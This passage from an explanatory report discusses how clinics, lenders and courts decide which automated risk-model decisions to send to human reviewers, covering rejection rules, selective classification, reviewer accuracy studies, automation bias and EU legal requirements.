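| Gap from the threshold in log-odds | 0.103 | 0.817 |
| Flip probability from blood-pressure errors | 26% | Below 0.0001% |
| Instability index, model built from 500 patients | 45% | 17% |
| Instability index, model built from 40,830 patients | 14% | Below 0.0001% |

With the smaller sample, a clinic that only changed the inputs would miss G. With the larger sample, A's blood-pressure reading is a bigger source of doubt than the model, so retraining alone would understate the risk of a reversal. The calculation assumes that retraining shifts every patient's log-odds equally, but it usually shifts them more for patients with extreme inputs.

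Neither check finds stable errors that the retrained models share. For example, if the developers had recorded many heart attacks as other illnesses, every model trained on their data would tend to underestimate the risk.

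## Deciding which cases go to a person

A clinic or lender needs a routing rule to act on its flags. The rule sets how doubtful a case must be to leave the automatic process and what happens to it next. Scher and Trügler suggest that a person could assess an insurer's less robust decisions, but they don't work out when this is worth the money. That depends on how much a review costs compared with a mistake and how often the reviewer does better than the model.

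### Rejection at a fixed cost

The oldest kind of rule lets the model reject a case, passing it to a person at a fixed penalty instead of deciding it. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) cites work on the idea from 1957 onwards and lists a 1970 paper by Chow among the first to describe the best such rule.

Suppose a mistake has a loss of 1, a review has a loss of d, and the reviewer is always right. If the model decides a case, the expected loss is the probability that its decision is wrong, so the case should go to the reviewer when that probability is above d. For example, if the decision threshold is 50% and d is 0.2, a calibrated model should send every case with a score between 20% and 80% to the reviewer.

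The clinic's 10% threshold implies that a missed treatment is nine times as bad as an unneeded one. If an unneeded treatment counts as a loss of 1 unit, the expected loss for a patient with risk p is 9p without treatment and 1 − p with it. If each review counts as a loss of 0.6 units, the clinic should review every patient with a score between 6.7% and 40%. That range includes patient A, but also patient F, whose score of 30% a vicinity search would not flag.

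F is in the range because the rule assumes that the reviewer will find the right answer. That assumption is reasonable when a person rereads a smudged form. But F's outcome is uncertain even to a doctor, so reviewing F can't save the 0.7 units the rule assumes.

### When a review is worth its cost

Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose a lender's model decides 10,000 applications and a check flags 1,000 of them. The model is wrong about 30% of the flagged applications and 5% of the rest, so without reviews it makes 300 + 450 = 750 errors. The table shows what happens if people decide all the flagged applications instead.

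| Reviewers' error rate on flagged applications | Total errors | Errors avoided | Reviews per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 450 | 300 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 550 | 200 | 5 |
| 20% | 650 | 100 | 10 |
| 30% | 750 | 0 | – |
| 40% | 850 | −100 | – |

At 20%, the reviews are worthwhile only if an error costs more than ten reviews. At 30%, the reviewers are no better than the model, and the lender gains nothing. In general, a review pays if

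(model's error rate − reviewer's error rate) × cost of an error > cost of a review

The gain also depends on flagging cases that the model often gets wrong. In 1,000 applications chosen at random, the model would make about 75 errors, while reviewers with a 20% error rate would make 200.

Banerjee and colleagues describe learning to defer as an extension of rejection that uses the predictions or expertise of the person who takes over. The method estimates how often the model and the reviewer are each wrong about a given type of case, and sends the reviewer only the cases where the reviewer is likely to do better than the model.

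Suppose half of 1,000 flagged applications come from self-employed people with handwritten accounts, and the other half come from people with short credit histories. The model is wrong about 30% of each group. Reviewers are wrong about 5% of the first group and 35% of the second. If the lender sends only the self-employed applicants to reviewers, it avoids 125 errors with 500 reviews, or four reviews per error avoided. Sending everyone doubles the number of reviews but avoids only 100 errors, because reviewers make 25 more errors than the model on people with short credit histories.

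To estimate these rates, the lender needs past applications that reviewers decided and whose outcomes are now known. If reviewers have seen only flagged applications, the lender has no evidence about how they would handle unflagged ones.

### Why a wrong borderline decision may cost little

Borderline cases may be the wrong ones to spend reviewers' time on. If the threshold balances the costs of the two mistakes, both decisions are almost equally good for a patient whose true risk is close to it. For the clinic, the expected net benefit of treating a patient with true risk p is

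9p − (1 − p) = 10 × (p − 0.10)

The expected loss from the wrong decision is therefore ten times the distance between the true risk and the threshold. In general, the multiplier is the harm of an unneeded intervention plus the benefit of a needed one. If A's true risk is 9.1%, the expected loss from treating A by mistake is 0.09 units. If F's true risk is 30%, the expected loss from leaving F untreated is 2 units, more than 20 times as much.

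A rule like Chow's gives A a much higher expected loss, 9 × 0.091 = 0.82 units. A better decision about A can't remove most of that loss, because it comes from not knowing who will fall ill.

This objection holds only if the threshold is well chosen. Suppose a lender's costs justify rejecting anyone whose risk of default is above 20%, but its software uses 50%. The software wrongly approves everyone with a score between 20% and 50%, and the loss is largest just below 50%. Reviewers could correct some of these decisions, but lowering the threshold to 20% would correct all of them without any reviews.

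A nearby crossing also doesn't guarantee that the true risk is close to the threshold. In the simple tree whose score jumps from 4% to 12% at 140 mmHg, a patient at 139 mmHg is borderline. If the tree's scores are right on both sides, the loss from a wrong decision is 0.6 units below the step and 0.2 above it. A search should therefore record the score at the crossing as well as the changed decision.

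Finally, the calculation covers only average losses. An insurer worried about liability may care more about being able to defend a rejection than about the average cost of a wrong one.

### New information or a second opinion

But new information is worth most near the threshold, where a small change in the estimated risk can change the decision. Its value is the probability that it changes the decision, multiplied by the average loss avoided when it does. The table gives this value for A, again with a standard deviation of 8 mmHg for blood-pressure errors.

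| What the clinic does for patient A | Expected gain (1 unit = harm of one unneeded treatment) |
|---|---|
| Asks a doctor who sees only A's age and blood-pressure reading | 0 |
| Takes a second reading and uses the average | 0.01 |
| Learns A's true blood pressure | 0.02 |
| Asks whether A smokes | 0.10 |

The doctor in the first row can't improve on a calibrated score that uses the same two facts. The last row uses the earlier smoking example, in which a fifth of patients like A smoke and have a risk of 15%. Finding a smoker avoids a loss of 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 units, so the average loss avoided per patient is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 units.

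A gain of 0.01 means that taking a second reading for 100 patients like A would prevent about as much harm as one unneeded treatment causes. That could still be worthwhile, because a reading takes a nurse only a few minutes. For patient B, learning the true pressure would be worth about 1/700 as much as for A. For the patient at 139 mmHg in the simple tree, it would be worth 0.09 units, because the risk there jumps well past the threshold.

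The clinic should first re-measure the input that could move the score across the threshold, then rerun the model. Averaging two blood pressure readings reduces the standard deviation of the error from 8 to 5.7 mmHg. This narrows the range of scores with a flip probability above 10% from 8.3–12.0% to 8.8–11.4%, so some flags disappear without a doctor's involvement. A doctor is most useful for the remaining patients if the appointment brings out facts the model doesn't use, such as smoking or family history.

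### Setting a target for the cases the model keeps

Often nobody can agree on the price of an error. Selective classification avoids the problem by having the model decide only the cases it is most confident about. The user sets either a target error rate for those cases or the share of cases to leave undecided. Ndaoud, Radchenko and Rava (2024), in *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal*, call the undecided cases indecisions and study this function:

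R(γ) = the lowest possible error rate among decided cases when a share γ of all cases stays undecided

If both kinds of mistake count equally, the best rule leaves the cases with probabilities closest to 50% undecided. Ndaoud and colleagues prove that the error rate R(γ) never rises as the share of indecisions γ increases, and that it has no jumps. Every achievable error rate therefore has a smallest share of indecisions that achieves it.

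The share of cases that must go to a person depends heavily on how well the inputs separate the two outcomes. In a simple example, a model uses one input that is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in each of two equally large outcome groups. If the groups' means are 4 apart, a model that decides every case is wrong 2.3% of the time, and leaving 3.9% of people undecided lowers the error rate among the rest to 1%. If the means are only 2 apart, the model is wrong 15.9% of the time, and it must leave 81% undecided to reach 1%.

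Ndaoud and colleagues prove a general version of this contrast for very small error targets. As the target shrinks, the share of indecisions needed approaches zero if the groups are more than half as far apart as they would have to be to meet the target without indecisions, and 100% if they are less than half as far apart.

With real data, the true probabilities are unknown. Their procedure trains a model on part of the data and applies it to a second part with known outcomes. It then removes the least certain cases until the error rate among the rest meets the target. They describe this as a heuristic without a guarantee, since it uses the same outcomes to choose the cut-off and to check it.

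Ndaoud and colleagues tried the approach on records of 6,172 American defendants, 2,990 of whom had reoffended. They averaged the predictions of four models, which used each defendant's age, sex, prior offences, days between arrest and screening, and score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. They split the records at random 100 times, each time using a quarter for training, a quarter for choosing the cut-offs and half for testing.

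One version of the rule had a separate target of 5% for each of the two kinds of error. It left about 98% of defendants undecided and still missed both targets. Among the defendants it did decide on, it wrongly predicted reoffending for 9.6% of those who did not reoffend and failed to predict it for 12.1% of those who did.

The small number of decisions helps explain the failure. If the rule also decided 2% of the records used for choosing the cut-offs, that was only about 31 people. With roughly 15 people of each kind, a single mistake would exceed a 5% target, so the procedure had to find cut-offs with no mistakes. Some cut-offs will achieve that by luck. At less strict targets, the errors in the test data stayed close to the intended levels.

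A routing rule can't make up for a model that is bad at separating high-risk people from low-risk people. Here, the rule would have sent nearly every defendant's case to a person.

### Limited reviewer time

If the number of reviewers is fixed, the user can set γ instead of the error rate. Ndaoud and colleagues say that researchers have explored this version relatively little, although it matches the way many organisations work. It's also easier to set up because it doesn't require outcomes. A lender whose staff can review 4% of applications can rank past applications by how doubtful they were and put the cut-off at the top 4%. However, this gives the lender no control over the number of errors among the other 96%.

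The workload varies even when the cut-off is right on average. If a lender flags an average of 40 applications a day and its staff can review 50, the number flagged will exceed 50 by chance on about one day in 20. The lender then has to choose which applications wait. Ranking them by the expected gain per minute of review makes better use of staff time than ranking them by doubt alone. An application that needs only a payslip could come before a more doubtful one that would take an hour to review and probably leave the decision unchanged.

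Reviewers also need time to check a random sample of unflagged applications. Suppose the lender checks 200 and finds errors in ten. It can then be 95% confident that the error rate among unflagged applications is between about 2.4% and 9%. This estimate covers only errors that a check can reveal, such as a wrong income figure.

### Combining the margin with nearby inputs

In September 2026, Banerjee and colleagues published a routing rule that includes a form of vicinity search. They train many versions of a model with different random seeds and keep those with similar accuracy, so the rule also takes predictive multiplicity into account. Each case gets a consistency score:

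consistency score = |average risk score − ½| − average change in the models' scores at nearby inputs

The first term is the ensemble margin, and the second is the local variability. Suppose three models give an applicant scores of 62%, 66% and 70%. The average is 66%, which is 16 percentage points from 50%, so the margin is 0.16. If small changes to the input move the models' scores by 5 percentage points on average, the consistency score is 0.16 − 0.05 = 0.11. Cases with a consistency score below a chosen cut-off go to a person. One passage in the paper has this inequality reversed, but the algorithm sends low-scoring cases to the person.

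The ½ is the decision threshold, so the clinic would have to replace it with 0.10. The nearby inputs also differ from the clinic's 10 mmHg change. Banerjee and colleagues turned each row of a table into text for a language model and made random changes to the model's internal representation of that text, so the size of the changes has no direct meaning in years or euros.

The paper measures the share of correct predictions that the rule sends to a person needlessly and the share of wrong predictions that it doesn't send. The table gives both for two tabular tasks, calculated from the outcomes in the paper. The Bank task is to predict which customers will open a savings deposit, and the Adult task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year.

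| Task | Models | All cases sent to a person | Correct predictions sent | Wrong predictions not sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 1 | 24% | 17% | 51% |
| Bank | 10 | 26% | 19% | 44% |
| Bank | 100 | 36% | 28% | 29% |
| Adult | 1 | 25% | 19% | 47% |
| Adult | 10 | 28% | 21% | 39% |
| Adult | 100 | 35% | 28% | 29% |

Banerjee and colleagues conclude that ensembles substantially reduce the risk of unchecked errors for a moderate increase in reviews. They also report that their way of choosing the cut-off leaves unchecked errors in only about 5% of all cases. In both tasks, these make up 29% of the errors, even with 100 models.

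The larger ensembles also sent more cases to a person, so part of their advantage comes from extra reviews. To separate this from the effect of ensemble size, the researchers would have to give a single model the same number of reviews. On Bank, ten models missed 44% of the errors, although the researchers describe small ensembles as nearly matching the full set of 100.

If reviewers are always right, as the paper assumes, the 100 Bank models and their reviewers would together be wrong in 5.4% of cases, down from 18.6% for the models alone. If the reviewers were wrong in 20% of the cases they received, the combined error rate would be about 12.6%, and avoiding each error would take six reviews instead of about three.

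Local variability seems to contribute little in the Bank and Adult tasks. Banerjee and colleagues compared each measure's ranking of cases with their ranking by disagreement among the 100 models, using a correlation that equals 1 for identical rankings. With ten models, the consistency score reached 0.859 on Bank and 0.865 on Adult, while the ensemble margin alone reached 0.858 and 0.869. The difference was larger in some text tasks, such as 0.885 against 0.851 for five models that judged whether two sentences meant the same thing. These figures concern disagreement between models, and the study did not set out to compare routing rules, so it remains open whether checking nearby inputs would catch any mistakes that the margin misses.

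### Unequal effects on groups

A rule that improves accuracy overall can reduce it for some people. Jones and colleagues tested selective classification, in which a model leaves some cases undecided, on five image and text datasets containing groups on which earlier models had performed unequally. Average accuracy rose on all five as the models decided fewer cases, but in a set of celebrity photographs where the task was to recognise hair colour, accuracy fell for the worst-performing group.

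In a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose for every group, but unevenly. When the model decided only half of the cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst, widening the gap between them from 12 to 20 percentage points.

Jones and colleagues tested whether such gaps result simply from making fewer decisions. They compared the real rule with a baseline that has the same numbers of right and wrong predictions but draws them at random, regardless of group. The real rule did considerably worse than the baseline for the worst group.

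This happens because models can be confidently wrong about a group. One of the tasks was to find fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the fluid with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and fail on patients who have fluid but no tube. Those are the patients who most need a diagnosis. A rule that sends only uncertain cases to a doctor will leave many of these patients with the model.

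A simple calculation shows how this happens. Suppose each prediction has a signed confidence, positive if the prediction is right and negative if it's wrong. Within each of three groups, these values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, but the groups have different means. The model leaves every case between −1 and 1 to a person.

| Mean signed confidence | Accuracy if the model decides everyone | Accuracy on the cases it keeps | Cases sent to a person |
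|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% | 48% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 67% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 67% |

The rule helps the first group most and harms the third, because most of the third group's confident predictions are wrong. Jones and colleagues prove that for symmetric distributions that meet a further condition on their shape, the accuracy before any rejection determines whether rejection helps or harms. They also found a partial remedy, which is to train models to be about equally accurate for every group. These models gained accuracy in every group when they rejected uncertain cases. This training requires knowing each training case's group, and the study did not cover tabular models.

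A vicinity search can also flag one group more often because its data are less precise. Suppose a lender accepts incomes above €30,000 and flags applicants whose flip probability is above 10%. If the error in an employee's income has a standard deviation of €600, the lender flags employees who earn between about €29,230 and €30,770. If the standard deviation is €4,500 for self-employed people, it flags those who earn between about €24,230 and €35,770.

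The difference reflects real uncertainty, but it makes self-employed applicants wait longer and provide more documents. Whether they benefit depends on how well the reviewers read their accounts. The lender can find out by recording how many applications it flags in each group, how long those applicants wait and how many decisions the reviews change. The random checks of unflagged applications should also cover every group, because the confident mistakes are among the unflagged applications.

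## What human reviewers do with the cases they are sent

Few researchers have tested whether people do better than the model on cases flagged by a vicinity search. In the closest studies, people saw cases with scores near a threshold, cases with wrong scores, or every case that came in, and results from one kind of case may not hold for another.

### Reviewers who know no more than the model

In *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (2018), Tan, Adebayo and colleagues compared COMPAS scores with human predictions for 1,000 American defendants. The defendants were sampled from the whole range of risk, so most were not borderline cases. Earlier researchers had paid crowd workers, people who do small tasks online, to predict from a few facts whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. Twenty workers judged each defendant, and Tan and colleagues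 turned their answers into a human risk score.

COMPAS and the workers were each right about 65% of the time, but often about different people.

| Whose prediction was right | Share of defendants |
|---|---|
| Both | 49.0% |
| COMPAS only | 16.2% |
| Workers only | 15.9% |
| Neither | 18.9% |

Someone who always knew which prediction to trust would have been right about 81% of the defendants. Tan and colleagues tried to learn which to trust by training models on the cases where COMPAS and the workers disagreed. The best combination reached an AUC of 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.07 across ten splits of the data. The workers' score alone reached 0.56, and COMPAS alone was no better than chance. COMPAS and the workers disagreed on only about 340 defendants, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

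The workers had no experience of criminal justice and knew only a few facts about each defendant. A judge or loan officer should know more. But the human score pooled 20 opinions, and on average about one worker in five disagreed with the majority. A lender that assigns one reviewer to each application would get less consistent decisions.

### Judges who override the algorithm

Professional experience doesn't guarantee better decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large city in the eastern United States. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges saw 37,855 cases of all kinds and could override the recommendation for any reason. They overrode it in 18% of cases, including more than half of those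 where the algorithm recommended detention.

It is hard to compare the judges with the algorithm because a lenient judge will see more misconduct simply by releasing more defendants, and because nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released.

Angelova and colleagues solve the first problem by holding the release rate fixed. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, they compare the result with releasing the 80% whom the algorithm scores as least risky. They address the second problem by comparing judges, since the court assigned cases almost at random. Lenient judges release some people whom strict judges would have detained, so the comparison shows how misconduct changes as more people go free. They extend that trend to estimate how much misconduct there would be if everyone below a given score were released.

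At the same release rates, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges could have improved their results by choosing their overrides with a coin toss.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for similar defendants. They seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing about someone else arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

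These judges chose when to overrule the algorithm, whereas a reviewer is sent the cases that were flagged. The judges also usually decided from a short report, before a hearing of less than five minutes. The 2.4 points therefore don't predict what would happen if a loan officer checked payslips for borderline applicants. But the differences between judges are a good reason for a lender to measure each reviewer's error rate separately. This takes many cases, because with 100 known outcomes, a measured error rate of 20% is uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way.

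### When the score itself is wrong

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better at spotting faulty scores. They answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide whether the county should investigate. Since 2016, a tool has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for a child's risk of being removed from home is 18 or higher, the tool marks the case as a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

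After the launch, the county discovered that the tool had been reading some inputs as zero. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores from the correct records and compared them with the ones the workers had seen. Most differences were small, but some moved a family across the threshold of 18. A vicinity search is meant to anticipate such crossings, but these errors had actually happened, and the workers didn't know about them. The study covered all scored calls on which the workers had discretion, including many with correct scores.

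The workers sent 66% of all "mandatory" cases for investigation, but only 57% of those that the tool had marked mandatory by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation if the correct score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. Social workers then visited the investigated families and offered services to more than half of those whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

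The workers corrected only some of the errors, since they still sent more than half of the wrongly marked families for investigation. Some of those investigations may have been justified for reasons outside the score. The main comparison also relies on the recalculated score, which is itself only a prediction.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to the original information was a key reason for the workers' success. The workers heard the call and could open the county's records, which held the correct values even when the tool had read zeros. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and new staff might not do as well. The researchers could not test either explanation, because they were analysing past decisions.

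### Telling reviewers that the model has deferred

People who rely on a tool can miss information that contradicts it, a tendency known as automation bias. One way to prevent this is to hide the model's prediction on doubtful cases and tell the reviewer that the model has deferred to them. Two experiments show that this message itself affects the reviewer.

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked participants to judge whether pictures from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. All 80 pictures had model scores in the range where the system defers to people. They were therefore borderline by score, but nobody had searched for nearby inputs that would change the decision. Each participant saw 20 pictures with no message, 20 with a notice that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction, and 20 with both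 the notice and the prediction.

Accuracy improved significantly when people learned that the model had deferred but did not see its prediction. The choice of pictures helps explain the improvement, because the researchers included equal numbers of each kind of right and wrong prediction, so the model was right only half the time. Participants had seen it get nine out of ten pictures right in the practice round. A clinic's model would probably do better than chance even for borderline patients, so hiding its prediction could do more harm there.

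*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested the same idea on 259 clinicians. Each chose treatments for nine hypothetical patients based on real people hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, in any combination, each with its own standard treatment. The clinicians decided the first three cases alone and the other six with an AI system. One randomly chosen group saw all of the system's predictions. For the other group, the researchers replaced every wrong prediction, and a few right ones, with the message "the model defers to you".

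The hidden predictions were therefore mostly wrong ones, which the researchers identified from the known diagnoses. No real flag is that accurate.

For conditions the system got wrong, clinicians working alone chose the right treatment 62% of the time. This fell to 50% when they saw the wrong predictions. Hiding the predictions reversed part of this drop, but the clinicians then withheld necessary treatment more often than when working alone. The effect was especially large among those who had never used AI in their practice. All of them had first ticked a box confirming that the model might or might not predict that the patient had the condition.

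The clinicians always reviewed the cases without AI first, so practice or tiredness may explain part of the difference from their baseline. Neither can explain differences between the two groups that used AI, because clinicians were randomly assigned to those groups.

A shift towards undertreatment can do more harm than a gain in accuracy prevents. If a deferral notice prevented ten unneeded treatments at the clinic but caused two missed ones, the clinic would make eight fewer errors but do more harm, because each missed treatment counts as much as nine unneeded ones.

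Recommendations can also sway people on borderline cases. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges could already see each defendant's predicted risk. In June 2011, the state began recommending against money bail for everyone with low or moderate risk. Near the threshold between moderate and high risk, the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright attributes this to judges expecting less blame for a mistake if they followed official advice. The study doesn't show whether the decisions became more accurate, but it suggests that a reviewer who agrees with a displayed recommendation may not have reached that conclusion independently.

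### Breast screening with fewer radiologists

*AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study in the Netherlands, led by Sarah Verboom at Radboud University, that divided mammogram reading between AI and radiologists. The AI system alone decided whether to recall a woman for further tests when its assessment was certain, and two radiologists read the remaining exams.

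The data came from 41,469 exams of 15,522 women in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018. According to RSNA, the strategy reduced the radiologists' workload by 38%. It would have recalled 23.6 women per 1,000, compared with 23.9 under standard reading, and detected 6.6 cancers per 1,000 instead of 6.7.

The system estimated its certainty separately from the probability of cancer. Verboom told Healthcare in Europe that the probability is not always a good guide to certainty, because neural networks tend to be overconfident. Even on the exams where the system was certain, it detected 85.4% of the cancers, compared with 88.9% for the radiologists (Applied Radiology, *Hybrid AI-Radiologist Mammography Strategy Cuts Workload by 38% Without Sacrificing Accuracy*, 2025). The system can therefore do worse than radiologists on some groups of exams even when overall detection rates are similar.

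The researchers applied the strategy to past exams and used the radiologists' original readings. None of these radiologists had received a deferral notice or spent a day reading only exams that were difficult for an AI system. The calculation assumes that they would have read the exams the same way under those conditions. Jabbour and colleagues tested this assumption and found it to be wrong for the clinicians in their study.

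### What to show a reviewer

A vicinity search finds a specific change that would reverse the decision, which ordinary confidence scores don't provide. *SparCAssist* (Zhang, Setty and Anand, 2022) describes a tool that shows such changes to people checking text classifiers, and demonstrates it on film reviews. The tool replaces up to five words until the model's decision changes, and highlights the replacements. The user then rates whether the new text is plausible and meaningful, and whether the new decision is what they would expect.

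The model's verdict should change when "I love this movie" becomes "I hate this movie", but not when "movie" is merely replaced with "film". Users rate each new verdict from 1 to 5. The tool subtracts each rating from 5 and averages the results to get a risk score for the model near that text. Ratings of 5 for the first change and 1 for the second would give a score of (0 + 4) / 2 = 2.

Zhang and colleagues built the tool for model developers and had not yet run a user study, so it is unknown whether seeing a crossing helps someone decide an individual case. It might direct a doctor to the right measurement or distract them from the rest of the file.

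For patient A, the clinic could present the information in this order:

| When | What the doctor sees | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first decision | The original blood-pressure record, including the number of readings | To find measurement or typing errors |
| Before the first decision | Facts the model doesn't use, such as smoking and family history | To add information |
| Before the first decision | A request to check blood pressure, the decisive input | To save time |
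| After the first decision | The risk score of 9.1% and the model's decision not to treat | To compare the two decisions |
| After the first decision | The nearest crossing when only pressure changes, at about 150 mmHg | To judge whether a plausible error would matter |

The evidence is strongest for showing reviewers the original record, because access to the county's files probably helped the child-welfare workers. The nearby input that changes the decision should be shown in the second stage, because it reveals the model's original decision. A doctor who learns that the decision changes to treatment at 150 mmHg can infer that it was no treatment at 145.

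An experiment with mock jurors gives another reason to record a decision before showing the model's output. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues published it in *Nature Health* in March 2026 (preprint titled *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*). They gave 282 people a fictional lawsuit about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed on a scan that an AI system had correctly flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, the radiologist read it first without AI and then again with it.

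About 75% of the participants sided with the patient when the radiologist did one reading, and 53% did when the radiologist did two. The radiologist's mistake and the patient's injury were the same in both versions, so the second reading changed only how people judged the radiologist's care. An insurer worried about liability might value that reduction, but more than half of the participants still sided with the patient.

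The experiment did not test whether reading twice improves diagnoses. According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, the researchers expect reading twice to reduce automation bias and anchoring (staying too close to the first answer one sees), although it may take longer. AJMC (2026) notes that it is also unknown whether reading twice would protect a radiologist when the AI system also misses the abnormality.

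### Reviewing some unflagged cases

Random checks of unflagged cases can also find input errors that a vicinity search misses. In Allegheny County, the tool sometimes read a value as zero when it wasn't. Suppose a lender's system makes the same mistake and records no missed payments for an applicant who has missed six. A search that varies this number by one will find no crossing, so it won't flag the application. Comparing the application with the original credit file would reveal the mistake. If such a fault affected 2% of unflagged applications, a random sample of 200 would have a 98% chance of including at least one of them.

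The lender can't clear these cases just because the reviewers agree with the model. In the data from Tan and colleagues, COMPAS and the crowd workers were both wrong on 28% of the defendants on whom they agreed. The researchers found no pattern that separated these defendants from the rest, so no obvious rule would have selected them for review. The lender therefore needs to check its sample against source documents and, where possible, later outcomes.

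Mixing the sample into the ordinary queue without labels also makes reviewers judge each case on its contents. If they received only flagged cases, they would know that the model's prediction was uncertain in every one, even without a notice. With a mixed queue, the lender can add a deferral notice to a random half of the flagged cases and see whether it changes the reviewers' decisions or the kinds of errors they make.

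### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A firm may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person has given explicit consent. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A lender that sends only borderline cases to a reviewer and automates the rest on either of these grounds must therefore offer these rights to the applicants whose cases were not flagged.

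The Court of Justice interpreted Article 22 broadly in *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), a case about a German credit agency whose score had contributed to a loan refusal. It held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A lender therefore can't assume that Article 22 stops applying because an employee signs off on each result. Neither the article nor the judgment requires anyone to test how the decision would change with slightly different inputs.

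The EU's AI Act classes many systems used for credit scoring, health insurance and criminal justice as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also requires resilience to errors and, where appropriate, measures against inputs designed to cause the model to make mistakes.

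Neither article applies to these systems yet, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Providers that breach their obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, 2026).

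The Act doesn't prescribe a neighbourhood check either. Owotogbe and colleagues point out that such rules set expectations without specifying how to audit robustness. They recommend starting with an explicit claim that specifies the system, the behaviour it should maintain, the conditions and the criterion for passing. The clinic might claim that its model keeps the same decision for at least 95% of patients when systolic pressure changes by up to 10 mmHg. A vicinity search could provide evidence for that claim, but not for robustness to other changes, such as a new patient population or a faulty database.
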